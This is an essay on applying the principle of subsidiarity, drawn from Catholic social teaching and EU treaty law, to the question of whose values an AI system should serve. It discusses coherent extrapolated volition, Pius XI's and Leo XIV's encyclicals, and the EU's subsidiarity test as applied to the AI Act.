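# Subsidiarity as a rule for deciding whose values an AI should serve

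## What subsidiarity says and why it bears on whose values an AI serves

Subsidiarity is the principle that a decision belongs to the most local community able to make it, and that a higher authority may take it over only when someone has shown the need. It is a working rule of European Union law and a long-standing part of Catholic social teaching, and in 2026 a papal encyclical applied it to artificial intelligence. The principle also matters to anyone who builds a powerful AI system, because people disagree about what is good and the system has to act on somebody's values.

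Suppose a village has to decide whether to bury its dead in a coffin or a shroud, how soon after death to bury them, who washes the body, and how near the stream the graves may lie. It has an AI system run the burial ground, assigning plots, arranging the digging and answering families' questions. The AI cannot follow everyone who has a view on these burials. A grieving family may want one thing and the village elders another. The regional health office worries about groundwater, and the national government may have a view on religious rites. Many of the billions of people in other countries would find some part of the village's custom strange.

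### What people would want if they knew more

Even when an AI knows whom to serve, it needs to know which of their wishes to follow, because people often ask for things that defeat their own purposes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives an everyday example. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade, and you bring that because your friend would want it if he knew what you know. In the version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B.

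Idealized values are what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had reflected longer. Arbital's article lists three ways to extend a person's judgment: more knowledge of facts and likely outcomes, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some added self-control. Its example of self-knowledge is a campaigner against green shoes who believes he acts out of goodness, but would change his mind if he could see how much he is driven by bitterness towards the people who wear them.

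Suppose the village's custom puts the graves beside the stream, and nobody knows that the stream feeds the well. Idealized villagers would know, and would very probably move the graves. They might also notice that the rule keeping incomers on the far side of the cemetery wall is based on an old feud, and drop it. But because the procedure starts from the villagers, it need not turn them into people who prefer cremation just because most of the world does.

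Researchers still take idealized values seriously as a target for AI. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the move away from revealed preferences, those people show through their choices, and adds minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish may override. *Positive Alignment* (2026) repeats the usual argument that people's present wishes may be confused, biased or self-destructive, but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Both papers allow for lasting differences between people, so it matters which people the AI starts with.

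### The people an AI starts from

An AI's extrapolation base is the set of people whose values it starts from and then idealizes. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), uses all of humankind, and the AI acts where their idealized wishes agree. Arbital's article considers other bases. If the designers added all mammals, the extrapolated wishes of animals might outvote the human ones, with results nobody can foresee. If they counted only the people who contributed to the AI project, everyone else would have reason to fight the project. The article leaves out the dead, largely because the living are a simple group to define and the dead can't object. That omission matters in a dispute over a graveyard. A reader's comment under the article proposes other bases, such as weighting people by their present influence or counting future generations.

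These groups are all either very large or picked for their part in building the AI. The method of idealizing would also work on a village.

Choosing a village as the base would hardly matter if enough knowledge and reflection led everyone to the same answer. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that they would not, because people do not build the ethics of their cultures on top of a shared human core. This position is theoretical, and nobody can yet test it by extrapolating two communities and comparing the results. But Arbital's article, which is sympathetic to CEV, also says that all human beings are unlikely to carry the same implicit moral questions. Critics and supporters therefore both give some reason to expect different bases to yield different answers, at least on some matters.

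The choice of base could affect what an AI does about burial. With a worldwide base, the AI acts only where idealized people broadly agree. Arbital's article supposes that nearly everyone would agree on not letting a runaway machine turn them into paperclips, but that they would never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should leave toppings alone. The choice between a coffin and a shroud seems much like the choice of toppings. An AI with a worldwide base might therefore protect the well but have no guidance on who washes the body, while one with a village base would find plenty of agreement to act on.

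The difference is sharper when outsiders care. CEV is not a simple majority vote, since strong wishes can outweigh weak ones. But suppose most of idealized humanity strongly objected to leaving bodies in the open air, and the idealized villagers still wanted to continue the practice. An AI using the worldwide base would then stop the rite, while one using the village base would help with it.

In one small real case, the rules depended on the community. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, reports that assemblies in Taipei and Tainan in 2023 produced different constitutions for AI models, meaning written statements of how a model should behave. The participants gave their actual views, so the result doesn't show whether the two cities would still differ after idealization.

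### A presumption for the more local unit

Subsidiarity is a rule for choosing between levels in a set of nested communities, such as village, region, country and world. In *Subsidiarity*, the philosopher Andreas Follesdal (2025) reduces its many versions to "a rebuttable presumption for the more local unit". A rebuttable presumption is an answer that stands until someone argues successfully against it, so the village has no absolute right to its graveyard. Because "more local" is a comparison, the rule works at every level, favouring the village over the region and the region over the country.

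In Follesdal's account, the presumption covers tasks and legal powers, which stay with the more local unit unless a more central one would achieve certain objectives more efficiently or effectively. He compares this with other ways of allocating authority. A constitution can list who does what, or it can leave every unmentioned power to the centre, which is the opposite presumption. It can also follow the all-affected principle, under which the people a decision affects should make it. Some writers call this principle "subsidiarity" too, but the two can lead to different results. If a village's graves foul a well downstream, the all-affected principle gives the downstream households a vote, while under subsidiarity the village stays in charge at first and the harm downstream is a possible reason for the region to step in.

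Subsidiarity's answer depends largely on what the "certain objectives" are, so whoever names them settles a good part of the dispute. Follesdal concludes that subsidiarity helps only when the ultimate objectives are given. If the burial rules are meant to keep water clean, the regional office has a strong claim to write them. If they are meant to honour the dead as their kin understand honour, it is hard to see what the office could do better.

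### Able and entitled

Subsidiarity is commonly worded as the rule that the lowest "competent" level should decide, but "competent" can mean able to do the job well, like a competent surgeon, or having jurisdiction, as a court can even if its judges are poor. In *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers*, the legal theorist Michael Da Silva (2023) separates the ability to address a problem from authority, which he defines as the power to decide without others interfering directly, for instance by imposing fines or substituting their own decision.

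The village may be entitled to decide where its graves go but unable to test the groundwater, while a regional laboratory may be able to run the test but have no say over the graves. Da Silva and Weinstock note in *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept* that most definitions join entitlement and ability through a proviso that the presumption favours the closest unit only if that unit can deal with the issue. A unit must therefore be able to deal with an issue before the rule entitles it to decide. An AI that predicts groundwater better than any council is able in this sense, but its skill alone does not settle whether it may decide where the graves go.

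Entitlement also leaves a gap because, as Da Silva points out, the features that make a group a candidate for some authority do not show which powers it should have. A province and a city may both claim control of language policy on the ground of self-determination, and that ground does not determine which should have it. The same problem could arise if the village council and the local congregation both claimed control of the graveyard.

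### Six things a subsidiarity rule has to settle

A complete theory, according to Da Silva and Weinstock, should explain when, why and to whom the presumption applies, and when an argument can defeat it. They also list eight questions that Da Silva (2023), in *Subsidiarity*, an encyclopedia entry, asks of any such theory. Some are about the concept itself: whether it is a single principle, what could justify it, how it relates to its neighbours. Others have to do with how a rule operates, such as who its subjects are, what "closeness" means, how one overcomes the presumption and what role the higher levels play. Together with Follesdal's attention to the burden of argument and to who decides, these practical questions come down to six:

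1. Which units count.
2. What the rule presumes.
3. What defeats the presumption.
4. Who bears the burden of proof.
5. Who judges.
6. What the higher level owes the lower.

Texts as unlike as a papal letter, a treaty article and a design for a superintelligence become comparable on these points.

Subsidiarity can apply to groups other than tiers of government. Da Silva (2025), in *Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups*, distinguishes a constitutional approach, which divides power among tiers of government, from an approach that protects bodies such as churches, unions and universities against the state. Under the constitutional approach, the village, the region or the country could decide about the graveyard, while under the other the congregation may have a claim against all three. An AI's extrapolation base could likewise be a congregation scattered over several villages.

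Da Silva separates subjects, such as health care, from issues, such as whether to approve one licence. What subsidiarity presumes depends on which of the two it allocates. If it allocates whole subjects, a village could lose all control over burial because of one polluted well, whereas allocating issues would let the region decide where graves go and leave the rites to the village.

The polluted well is a spillover, an effect of one community's decision on people outside it, and spillovers are an obvious ground for moving a decision to a higher level. Suppose instead that there is no spillover, and the village keeps its graves tolerably well but the regional office would keep them better. Under a sufficiency test, the village keeps the decision because it can achieve the aim well enough, while under a comparative test the decision moves to the regional office because it would achieve the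 aim better. Follesdal's "more efficiently or effectively" is comparative, the proviso about capability is closer to sufficiency, and the EU treaties use both tests. The choice of test matters a great deal for an AI, because a comparative test would leave very few decisions with a village once something much cleverer is available.

In Follesdal's version of subsidiarity, those who want to centralize bear the burden of proof. That burden can shift to the village almost unnoticed if the village must show that it is capable before it gets the presumption in its favor. Da Silva and Weinstock warn that where few local bodies can show this, the principle will tend to centralize. A rule for an AI would have to specify whether the AI follows the village's values or those of a larger group when there is little evidence about the village's capability.

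Someone must also judge whether the case for moving a decision to a higher level succeeds, and Follesdal observes that theories differ over who gets that authority. A regional office that rules on its own claim to the graveyard has an interest in the outcome. In the EU, national parliaments may object to such a move and judges may review it. An AI that picks its own extrapolation base would also be judging its own case, unless its designers give that job to someone else.

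Two of Follesdal's examples differ widely on what the higher level must do for the lower one. In the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) league, the Grand Council's duty was mainly to stay out of each nation's internal affairs, and it dealt only with common concerns such as war and treaties. The Confucian philosopher Mencius put the family first and the community second, but he held that a ruler had to help people whom neither could support. Catholic teaching similarly combines the presumption in favor of the lower level with a duty to help. A region with that duty would pay for the groundwater test, give the village the results and let the village decide.

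An AI could help in the same way, by telling the villagers about the well and waiting for their answer, or it could compute what they would answer if they knew and act on that. Both approaches start from the village's values, but the second takes the decision away from the village. In an interview (Kamiya and Tang, 2026), Tang draws this contrast by comparing extrapolation to sending a digital double to the gym in your place, so that the double grows strong while you lose your muscles. Tang prefers "coherent blended volition", a variation on CEV by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which goes back to the people themselves at every step. Tang also suggests that each group could have its own AI system tuned to its own values, with the systems communicating with one another and none having authority over the others.

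That comes close to a local version of extrapolated values, but it has no system at the top, so it lacks the higher level to which subsidiarity would sometimes send a decision. Otherwise, writers on subsidiarity and writers on extrapolated values rarely discuss each other's subject. The idea of a local default, under which an AI takes the smallest suitable community as its extrapolation base unless someone shows that it needs a larger one, therefore rests partly on analogy. The analogy is weak in one respect, because treaties give powers to bodies of living people, who can protest when a higher level oversteps. When a village serves only as an extrapolation base, a machine works out the decision from what the villagers value, and the villagers themselves don't decide. A rule about who decides therefore needs further argument before it can support a rule about whose values count.

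## The encyclicals of 1931 and 2026

Since 1891, popes have set out the Catholic Church's teaching on work, property and the state in a series of public letters called encyclicals. Pius XI gave subsidiarity its standard wording in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), when governments were taking over much of social life. Leo XIV returned to the principle in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), where his main worry is the power of technology companies.

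### Taparelli and Ketteler

Subsidiarity is older than either encyclical. Armstrong (2016) traces it to two nineteenth-century clergymen who worked independently: Luigi Taparelli d'Azeglio, an Italian Jesuit, and Wilhelm von Ketteler, bishop of Mainz in Germany.

Taparelli's superiors had demoted him to a college in Palermo and told him to teach natural law, the branch of moral philosophy that derives rules from human nature. His course became a treatise in the early 1840s. He observed that people usually belong to a large society through the families, towns and guilds that make it up. He took his term for this arrangement from grammar, where "hypotaxis" means placing one clause under another. A subordinate clause has its own subject and verb but still belongs to the sentence. Similarly, a small society should keep its own unity without breaking up the larger one, and the larger one should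 look after the whole without destroying its parts. Pius XI later recommended the treatise to university students.

Ketteler came to the subject through a conflict with the Prussian state. He entered its civil service in 1835 and left three years later, according to Ohio University's *Bishop Kettler*, when the government in Berlin took police action against the Catholic hierarchy, particularly the archbishop of Cologne. The historian Michael Kißener quotes him as tracing all revolutions to the idea of a state with unlimited power, an idea that the monarchs of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries had developed, most fully in Prussia. Ketteler rejected this idea but was not a democrat, though he twice won a seat in a parliament.

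Another two generations passed before anyone turned these concerns into a formula. *Evolution of the Principle of Solidarity*, by the canon lawyer Eugenio Corecco, credits Gustav Gundlach, a German Jesuit, with stating subsidiarity as an abstract principle. Gundlach's wording reached the pope through a colleague.

### A letter drafted in secret

Pius XI wanted an encyclical for the fortieth anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter defending fair wages, private property and workers' associations. He bypassed the Vatican's offices and gave the job to the head of the Jesuits, Wlodimir Ledochowski. Ledochowski passed it to Oswald von Nell-Breuning, a German Jesuit of about forty who had written his doctorate on the morality of the stock exchange.

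The Church's best-known argument for leaving decisions to lower bodies was largely the work of one adviser, Nell-Breuning, who wrote in secret for the pope. *The Drafting of Quadragesimo Anno* (1985) gives his account. Even the superior of the house he lived in did not know what he was writing. He met the pope once, and the only remark he could recall exactly was "You have a poor typewriter." Since he could not consult anyone openly, he steered the meetings of the Königswinter group, a circle of Catholic social thinkers, towards the subjects he needed. Its members were later astonished to find so many of their own ideas in the encyclical. He relied on Gundlach for the social philosophy. Three Latinists polished his rough Latin one after another, and only Nell-Breuning checked whether they had changed the meaning. At eighty, he called the procedure "frighteningly irresponsible".

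The letter appeared in the second year of the Depression. Pius XI wrote that unemployment had ruined the prosperity of nations and endangered public order, and that an "economic dictatorship" had displaced free competition. Anton Rauscher (1969), in *Das Subsidiaritätsprinzip in der Kirche* ("The Principle of Subsidiarity in the Church"), names two political dictatorships, Fascist Italy and communist Russia, as the threats that made the principle so timely.

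Italy's government had organized each trade into an official syndicate and banned strikes. Workers could decline to join their syndicate but still had to pay its dues and obey its labour agreements. Pius XI wrote a passage on this system himself and sent it to Nell-Breuning to insert in the encyclical. In it he praises the peace between classes, then reports that some people fear the state is "substituting itself for free activity" when it should confine itself to giving help. Nell-Breuning took the praise for diplomatic irony. Mussolini evidently took the passage as an attack, because he turned on the Catholic youth organizations. Misner (2004) adds that in Italy the crisis following the 1929 agreement between Church and state overshadowed the encyclical.

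In 1933 the Austrian chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, announced that he would reform the constitution in the spirit of *Quadragesimo Anno*. The result was an authoritarian state, which Pius XI praised. Nell-Breuning, who had drafted the encyclical, was dismayed, since it leaves people free to choose their form of government. He came to blame the misunderstanding chiefly on the passage the pope had inserted, but also on his own poor description of the new order of trades. The episode shows a weakness in the encyclical, which gives no reliable way to tell an association that people formed themselves from one that a government set up in their name.

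### What paragraphs 78 to 80 say

Nell-Breuning held that readers should interpret an official document by its wording, not by what its drafter or the pope intended. The relevant text here is three paragraphs long.

In paragraph 78, Pius XI says that individualism has nearly destroyed the rich social life that once existed in associations of many kinds, so that "there remain virtually only individuals and the State". He thinks this is also bad for the state, because it has inherited all the burdens the associations used to carry. For example, if a village's burial society collapses, the council or a ministry tends to end up digging the graves and paying for the funerals of the poor.

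In paragraph 79, Pius XI concedes that conditions have changed and that only large associations can now do many things that small ones once did. He is therefore not asking to restore a medieval division of labour. A village that once judged its water by taste may need a laboratory after a factory opens upstream, and the principle allows for that. By the same reasoning, a task could return to a smaller group. If a cheap instrument or an AI system let the villagers test the water themselves, the case for the laboratory would weaken.

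Pius XI then calls it "gravely wrong" for the community to take over work that individuals can manage by their own efforts, and an injustice to give a larger body the work that "lesser and subordinate organizations can do". He objects to these transfers because they would wrong the people who were doing the work, not because they would be inefficient. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to move the work.

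Pius XI's rule is a sufficiency test, so a village that can run its own graveyard keeps it even if a regional office or a very capable AI would run it better. But he does not say how well a body must perform before it "can do" a task, and a strict enough standard would turn the sufficiency test into a comparative one.

The paragraph ends with the reason for the ban, which is that every social activity ought to help the members of the social body and "never destroy and absorb them". A higher body therefore has a duty to help lower ones as well as not to absorb them. The principle takes its name from *subsidium*, the Latin word for help.

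In paragraph 80, Pius XI argues that a state that leaves matters of lesser importance to subordinate groups will be freer to do what only it can do, which he lists as "directing, watching, urging, restraining". He promises rulers that their authority will be stronger as a result. The phrase "lesser importance" is awkward, however, because he does not say to whom. Washing a body before burial is a trifle to a ministry but may be the most important part of the day for the family.

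The state is to direct and restrain as occasion requires, but none of the three paragraphs specifies who judges what the occasion requires. In practice, it will usually be the state. Moreland (2018) remarks that statements of the principle have been terse and straightforward, while its application to particular legal questions has not. The official *Compendium* of Catholic social teaching devotes two of its hundreds of pages to the principle.

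### Why "lowest possible level" is only part of it

The American legal scholar Patrick Brennan argues that subsidiarity in Catholic teaching rests on a claim about what societies are, namely that families, churches, unions and towns have functions and authority of their own. On his reading, the state has to respect that authority and, where necessary, help them exercise it. He rejects the common summary of subsidiarity as the rule that the lowest possible level should decide, and he also denies that it is a call to devolve power.

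Devolution is different because it starts with a central power that hands down some of its authority and may later take it back. If a ministry devolves funerals to a village congregation, the congregation acts with the ministry's permission. In Brennan's view, the congregation never needed permission, because burying its members with its own rites is part of what a congregation does. The same distinction could apply to an AI company that lets communities adjust how its model behaves. If the company regards this as a product setting, it can withdraw it in the next release, but it would need a reason to do so if it thought the communities had a right to it all along.

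A "lowest possible" rule can also assign a task to the wrong body. Each household could probably manage a funeral alone, so a rule that always favoured the smallest capable body would move funerals from the congregation to households. Brennan's reading doesn't require this. The encyclical supports him, since its lower bodies include groups that aren't defined by territory. Pius XI compares the guilds formed by people who share a trade with the towns founded by people who live near one another, and he treats both as natural, or nearly so.

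Rauscher also warns against reading the principle to mean that small groups should be left to themselves as far as possible and cooperate only when they must. He does not see help from a larger body as a necessary evil, because it lets the smaller one do new and better things that it could not have done alone. He credits Nell-Breuning with pointing this out early on. He measures how "close" a community is by how well it helps its members develop, where most people would use its size or distance.

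This richer version of the principle requires an account of what a family or a congregation is for. Catholic teaching takes its account from natural law, which many people reject. The Protestant ethicist Trutz Rendtorff went further and called subsidiarity a political principle that helped Church institutions protect their own position in a secular society. Rauscher replied that it holds for all societies. He cited the political scientist Theodor Eschenburg, who thought that it applied to every kind of human community and that people well beyond the Catholic Church accepted it. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which brought subsidiarity into the law of a religiously mixed Europe, suggests that Eschenburg was right about its appeal. But the governments there adopted a rule about levels, which people can accept without believing that a guild has a natural function. An AI developer with users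 of every religion would probably also have to adopt the rule without that belief, and would then need another argument for the duty to help.

### John XXIII and a worldwide authority

By the 1960s, governments in much of Europe were running pensions, hospitals and large industries. In *Mater et Magistra* (1961), John XXIII quoted the 1931 formula and accepted that states now had to do more, such as limit unemployment and narrow the gap between richer and poorer regions. Leo XIV sums up his position as a balance in which citizens and groups organize themselves, and the state coordinates and supports them without stifling their freedom.

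Pius XI had asked nations to cooperate through pacts and institutions. John XXIII went much further in *Pacem in Terris* (1963), arguing that some problems had become too large and urgent for any single government to solve and that the world needed a public authority to deal with them. He applied subsidiarity to this authority as well. It was to relate to states as a state relates to families and associations, taking on problems that concern everyone while leaving states their own functions and making these easier to perform. He also required that nations set it up by consent, because an authority that powerful countries imposed by force would serve the interests of a few.

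John XXIII saw subsidiarity as a reason both to create a global level of authority and to restrain it. A rule that an AI should start from local values could follow the same pattern. A village would decide about its own rites, and a worldwide body would decide about dangers that no village can contain, such as engineered diseases. The doctrine does not allow anyone to acquire worldwide power first and ask for consent afterwards. Sixty years later, Leo XIV thought that something like this had happened.

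### Companies at the highest level

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Holy See Press Office (2026) released it ten days later. Christopher Olah, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, took part in the encyclical's official presentation (International Center for Law and Religion Studies, *Magnifica Humanitas and the Organic Evolution of Catholic Social Teaching*, 2026).

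Leo XIV opens his encyclical with two building projects from the Bible. The builders of the Tower of Babel share a single language, technology and direction, which leaves no room for difference. Nehemiah, who rebuilds the walls of Jerusalem, surveys the ruins, calls the families together, gives each a section of the wall and listens to their concerns. In paragraph 13, the pope says that everyone today likewise has a section of the wall, and he calls this "the logic of subsidiarity". His list of builders includes scientists, entrepreneurs, workers, legislators, popular movements and faith communities, most of which are not levels of government. The families do not work alone, since Nehemiah coordinates them.

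Paragraphs 68 to 70 restate the older doctrine. Higher authorities should protect and promote the freedom of individuals, families, local communities and the organizations between them and the state, rather than supplant them. Decisions should be made as close as possible to the people involved, so that they take part instead of just receiving what others have decided. Leo XIV adds that subsidiarity gives the state no excuse to withdraw. Following John Paul II, he also holds that the state may step in when necessary but must not permanently replace the bodies it is helping. A higher authority can therefore take over a decision in an emergency, but should return it afterwards. This matters for AI systems because whoever takes over a task with software may have little reason to return it, and the people who used to do it may forget how.

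The new argument is in paragraph 71, where Leo XIV writes that the highest level in the digital world "is not the State, but rather major economic and technological actors". These companies hold the expertise and the data, and they decide who gets access to a service, what people see there, how they interact and which economic opportunities they have. The Acton Institute, an American think tank, notes that this is the first time in centuries that states have not been the highest-level entities. The New Digest's *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Good* says the argument challenges constitutional thinkers who have assumed that the main threat to rights comes from the state.

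Leo XIV places companies above states because they set the conditions of everyday life, a power he calls *de facto*. He does not say that they are entitled to it, and later in the letter he rejects "the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". It is fair to doubt whether companies really stand above states, which can still tax them, fine them or ban their products. Leo relies on these powers when he asks states to make the rules.

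Pius XI gave the state a rightful job of directing and restraining as well as a duty to help, but Leo XIV gives the companies no such job. He says they may not impose their processes from above in an opaque and one-sided way, and he names four safeguards: independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data, and ways for people to seek redress. States and international institutions must provide fair rules so that local communities, schools, universities, religious institutions and associations have a voice in choices about employment, access to services and data management.

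These demands are milder in one respect than the ban of 1931. Pius XI told the higher body to leave alone what the lower one could do, whereas the safeguards in paragraph 71 let the company keep the task if it is open about its work and gives others a part in it. Paragraph 109 is stronger, because Leo XIV says there that subsidiarity means protecting communities' ability "to make choices and corrections", and he objects to confining them to oversight after someone else has set the standards. A company that published its model's rules and invited comments might satisfy paragraph 71, but it would hardly satisfy paragraph 109 unless the communities could change the rules.

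### Subsidiarity without solidarity

Leo XIV describes solidarity as the recognition that each person's future is connected to everyone else's. In paragraph 73 he pairs it with subsidiarity, using Benedict XVI's warning that subsidiarity without solidarity becomes "merely the protection of particular interests", and that solidarity without subsidiarity becomes a kind of welfare that does not teach anyone responsibility.

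Both failures could occur with AI. Suppose a prosperous village has an AI that serves its values, and the villagers want to keep their graves where they are, although water draining from them reaches a poorer settlement downstream. An AI that considered only the village would help them do it. Solidarity requires the village to take the people downstream into account. It also requires more than avoiding harm to others. Even if nobody has harmed the settlement, it may be too poor to have an AI that speaks its language or knows its customs. Leo XIV says elsewhere that algorithms, data and digital platforms are among the goods meant for everyone, and that concentrating them in a few hands creates a new imbalance. On that view, the settlement has a claim to assistance in getting its own AI.

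A generous AI could fail in the opposite way, by managing every village's affairs for it. The villagers would be well looked after but no longer in charge of anything. Audrey Tang makes much the same complaint about sending a digital double to the gym.

Human rights, like solidarity, limit the local community. Leo XIV treats these rights as universal and inviolable, and writes that communal ideologies are worthless unless they lead to the flourishing of individual persons. A community's values therefore would not justify an AI in harming one of the community's members. This limit rests on the doctrine's claim that reason can discover values that apply to everybody. Someone who doubts that such values exist would need another basis for protecting a dissenter within the community.

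### Whose morality an AI learns

In paragraph 107, Leo XIV argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, is not enough. If nobody can openly discuss a system's ethical framework, he says, the people in charge of it will build in their own ideas of right and wrong, and everyone else will depend on these ideas without seeing them. Making the machine more moral does not solve this as long as a few people determine what counts as moral. He wants politics to slow things down where necessary so that communities can still take part and ask questions.

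The pope partly answers the question of whose values an AI should serve when he says that a handful of developers should not settle it among themselves. He also wants to restore technology to "the plurality of human cultures and ways of life", which seems to favour local values. He recalls Paul VI's view that social teaching cannot offer a single response valid everywhere and that each Christian community should interpret the situation in its own country.

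He does not say, however, that developers should train a model on the values of a particular community. Nor does he explain how they would choose the community when a user belongs to a village, a congregation and a profession at once, or what the model should do when the village and the congregation disagree. The letter leaves unsettled much of the disagreement between supporters of local defaults, who could quote the line about plurality, and supporters of one worldwide standard, who could quote the passages on universal rights.

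Idealized values get even less support, because everything Leo XIV asks for involves living people who take part, object and correct. He writes that AI systems have no moral conscience and do not understand what they produce, and that human intelligence, with its conscience and freedom, must always guide technology. His account of what machines understand is open to dispute, but anyone who shares it will be reluctant to let a machine work out what the villagers would want if they knew more, even if it starts from their own values. Catholic subsidiarity thus gives fairly direct support to villagers who want a say in how an AI runs their graveyard, and much weaker support to an AI that decides for them.

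### Does the Church follow its own rule?

The most familiar objection to subsidiarity is that it comes from the Catholic Church, one of the most hierarchical institutions in the world. The pope appoints nearly all bishops, and canon law allows no appeal against his decisions. One might expect a church that defends the authority of lower bodies to give its own more power.

In 1946 Pius XII quoted the formula of 1931 and said that it was valid for social life at every level, including the life of the Church, "without prejudice to its hierarchical structure". Few theologians followed this up, according to Rauscher, and during the preparations for the Second Vatican Council (1962–1965) many bishops and theologians thought that the Church could or even must be exempt from subsidiarity. Rauscher gives three reasons for their view. The first is that Christ is the head of the Church and all its life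 flows from him to the members, which reverses the idea of building society from below. The second is that bishops and priests receive their mission from above. The third is that the unity of the Church in belief and sacraments might seem to rule out a variety of opinions and groups.

Rauscher's main reply is that the Council described the Church in a different order, beginning with the "People of God", meaning all the baptized, and explaining the offices of bishop and priest as a service to them. He argues that authority is compatible with subsidiarity, since a monarchy can respect its lower bodies as well as a republic can, and the same should hold for a hierarchy. Disputes over staff and money went to bodies at the level of the diocese, a bishop's territory, where the circumstances of an individual case were easily lost, so he proposes new bodies closer to the parishes, with real powers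 of their own. But he prefers to speak of subsidiarity rather than democracy in the Church, because he holds that the core of a bishop's office cannot rest on a vote.

This reply is stronger on doctrine than on administration. If the Church's beliefs come from revelation, a parish could not define them for itself, so subsidiarity hardly applies. But a parish could look after its own buildings, money and staff. Rauscher shows that a pope or bishop may leave these matters to the parish, but not what the parish can do if he takes them back. Pius XII's proviso doesn't settle this either. Communities that relied on an AI developer's promise to consult them would be in a similar position as long as the developer kept the final say over the model.

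In paragraph 87, Leo XIV calls subsidiarity the guiding principle for the Church's own governance. He asks for participatory bodies that are "genuine, rather than merely nominal", which suggests that some existing ones are nominal. He also encourages regular assessments of how Church leaders exercise their responsibilities, as a means of learning and correction. He does not propose letting anyone outside the hierarchy overrule them.

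## The test in the EU treaties and how judges apply it

Pius XI did not say how well a small community must perform a task to keep it. The European Union had to be more precise, because its version of subsidiarity is a legal test that judges can use to strike down a law.

### How the principle entered EU law

On 14 February 1984 the European Parliament adopted a draft Treaty on European Union. Under the draft, the Community, the EU's forerunner, would take on only those tasks that states could carry out more effectively together than separately. Governments never ratified it. According to the European Parliament's fact sheet *The principle of subsidiarity*, the Single European Act of 1986 included a version of the principle for environmental policy, without using the word "subsidiarity". The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 then made subsidiarity a general rule.

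One champion of subsidiarity was Jacques Delors, the French politician who led the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws, from 1985 to 1995. Barber (2005), in *The Limited Modesty of Subsidiarity*, notes a suggestion that Delors's Catholic roots influenced his support. Supporters of the principle did not necessarily agree on what it meant. Demond (2007), in *Justifying an Analysis of the Ecclesiological Development of Subsidiarity*, cites a contribution to a 1991 colloquium named after Delors in which Lord Mackenzie-Stuart, a former president of the Court of Justice, counted no fewer than thirty possible meanings.

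In 1997 the governments tried to narrow the treaty test with a protocol to the Treaty of Amsterdam, *Protocol (No 30) on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1997). Under its three guidelines, the Community should consider whether a problem crosses borders in ways that states cannot deal with satisfactorily, whether leaving it to them would conflict with the treaty or significantly damage member states' interests, and whether Community action would bring clear benefits because of its scale or effects. Whoever proposes a law has to use qualitative indicators or, wherever possible, numbers to support the claim that the Community would do better than the states. The protocol also allows the Community's role to grow or shrink, and the Community should cut back or end its action when it is no longer justified.

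The Lisbon Treaty, signed in 2007, replaced this protocol with one that drops the three guidelines, keeps the requirement for indicators and lets national parliaments object to proposals. It also moved the principle to Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, where it remains.

### The clauses of Article 5(3)

Article 5 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) starts from a different principle, conferral, under which the Union has only the powers that the member states gave it and they keep all others. Lawyers call these powers "competences", which here refers only to entitlement. Subsidiarity governs how the Union uses a power it already has, based on who is able to achieve a given aim.

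Subsidiarity applies only outside the Union's "exclusive competence", which covers areas such as customs duties and the monetary policy of the euro countries. Most disputes are about shared powers, which include the internal market, the environment, consumer protection and transport. A state may legislate on these matters until the Union does, and then loses the power to the extent that the Union has used it. The presumption in favour of the states therefore matters most before the Union has acted.

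The Union may act "only if and in so far as" two conditions hold. The words "in so far as" allow a partial transfer of authority. A regional office that took over groundwater testing under a similar clause would not also gain authority over funeral rites.

The first condition, the sufficiency test, is that the objectives of the proposed action "cannot be sufficiently achieved by the Member States". The Lisbon Treaty added that this covers action at central, regional or local level, so the condition isn't met if towns can do the work. But Article 5(3) doesn't determine whether the towns or the national government should then do it, so a village could not use it to stop its own government from taking over its graveyard. *Challenging the subnational dimension of the principle of subsidiarity*, an essay on this addition, argues that the core provisions give regional and local authorities no meaningful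 role.

The second condition is comparative. The Union must be able to achieve the objectives better than the member states can, and the reason must be "the scale or effects of the proposed action". Pollution that drifts across a border is an example of effects, and a satellite network too expensive for one country is an example of scale. Having more intelligent officials would not be enough. The same clause in a rule for AI would prevent a system from taking over a village's decisions just because it was more intelligent than the villagers.

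The Union may act only if both tests are met. The village would therefore keep its graveyard even if it ran it badly, as long as the region would do no better. The 1997 protocol blurred this case by stating that aims the states cannot sufficiently achieve "can therefore be better achieved" by the Community. This does not follow, because a region may have no laboratory to test the water that a village fails to test. Article 5(3) now has "but can rather" instead of "and can therefore", though "therefore" still appears in EU laws and judgments.

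Once the Union is allowed to act, a separate rule, proportionality, limits the content and form of its action to what the treaties' objectives require.

### The argument for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, imposes stricter duties on AI systems that pose greater risks. When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it had to explain why the member states could not achieve the Act's aims on their own. It argued that AI often relies on large and varied datasets, and that companies can build it into any product or service that circulates in the single market. It also said that differing national rules were emerging, which would obstruct trade, create legal uncertainty and fail to protect safety and fundamental rights across the Union. It added that only common action could protect Europe's digital sovereignty and help Europe shape global standards.

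The final text states the conclusion in recital 176, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. The recital lists the law's aims, including a better internal market, trustworthy AI and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. It then repeats the treaty's formula that the states cannot sufficiently achieve these aims and the Union can achieve them better. An earlier recital gives as reasons that certain states had already explored their own rules and that differences between those rules could fragment the market.

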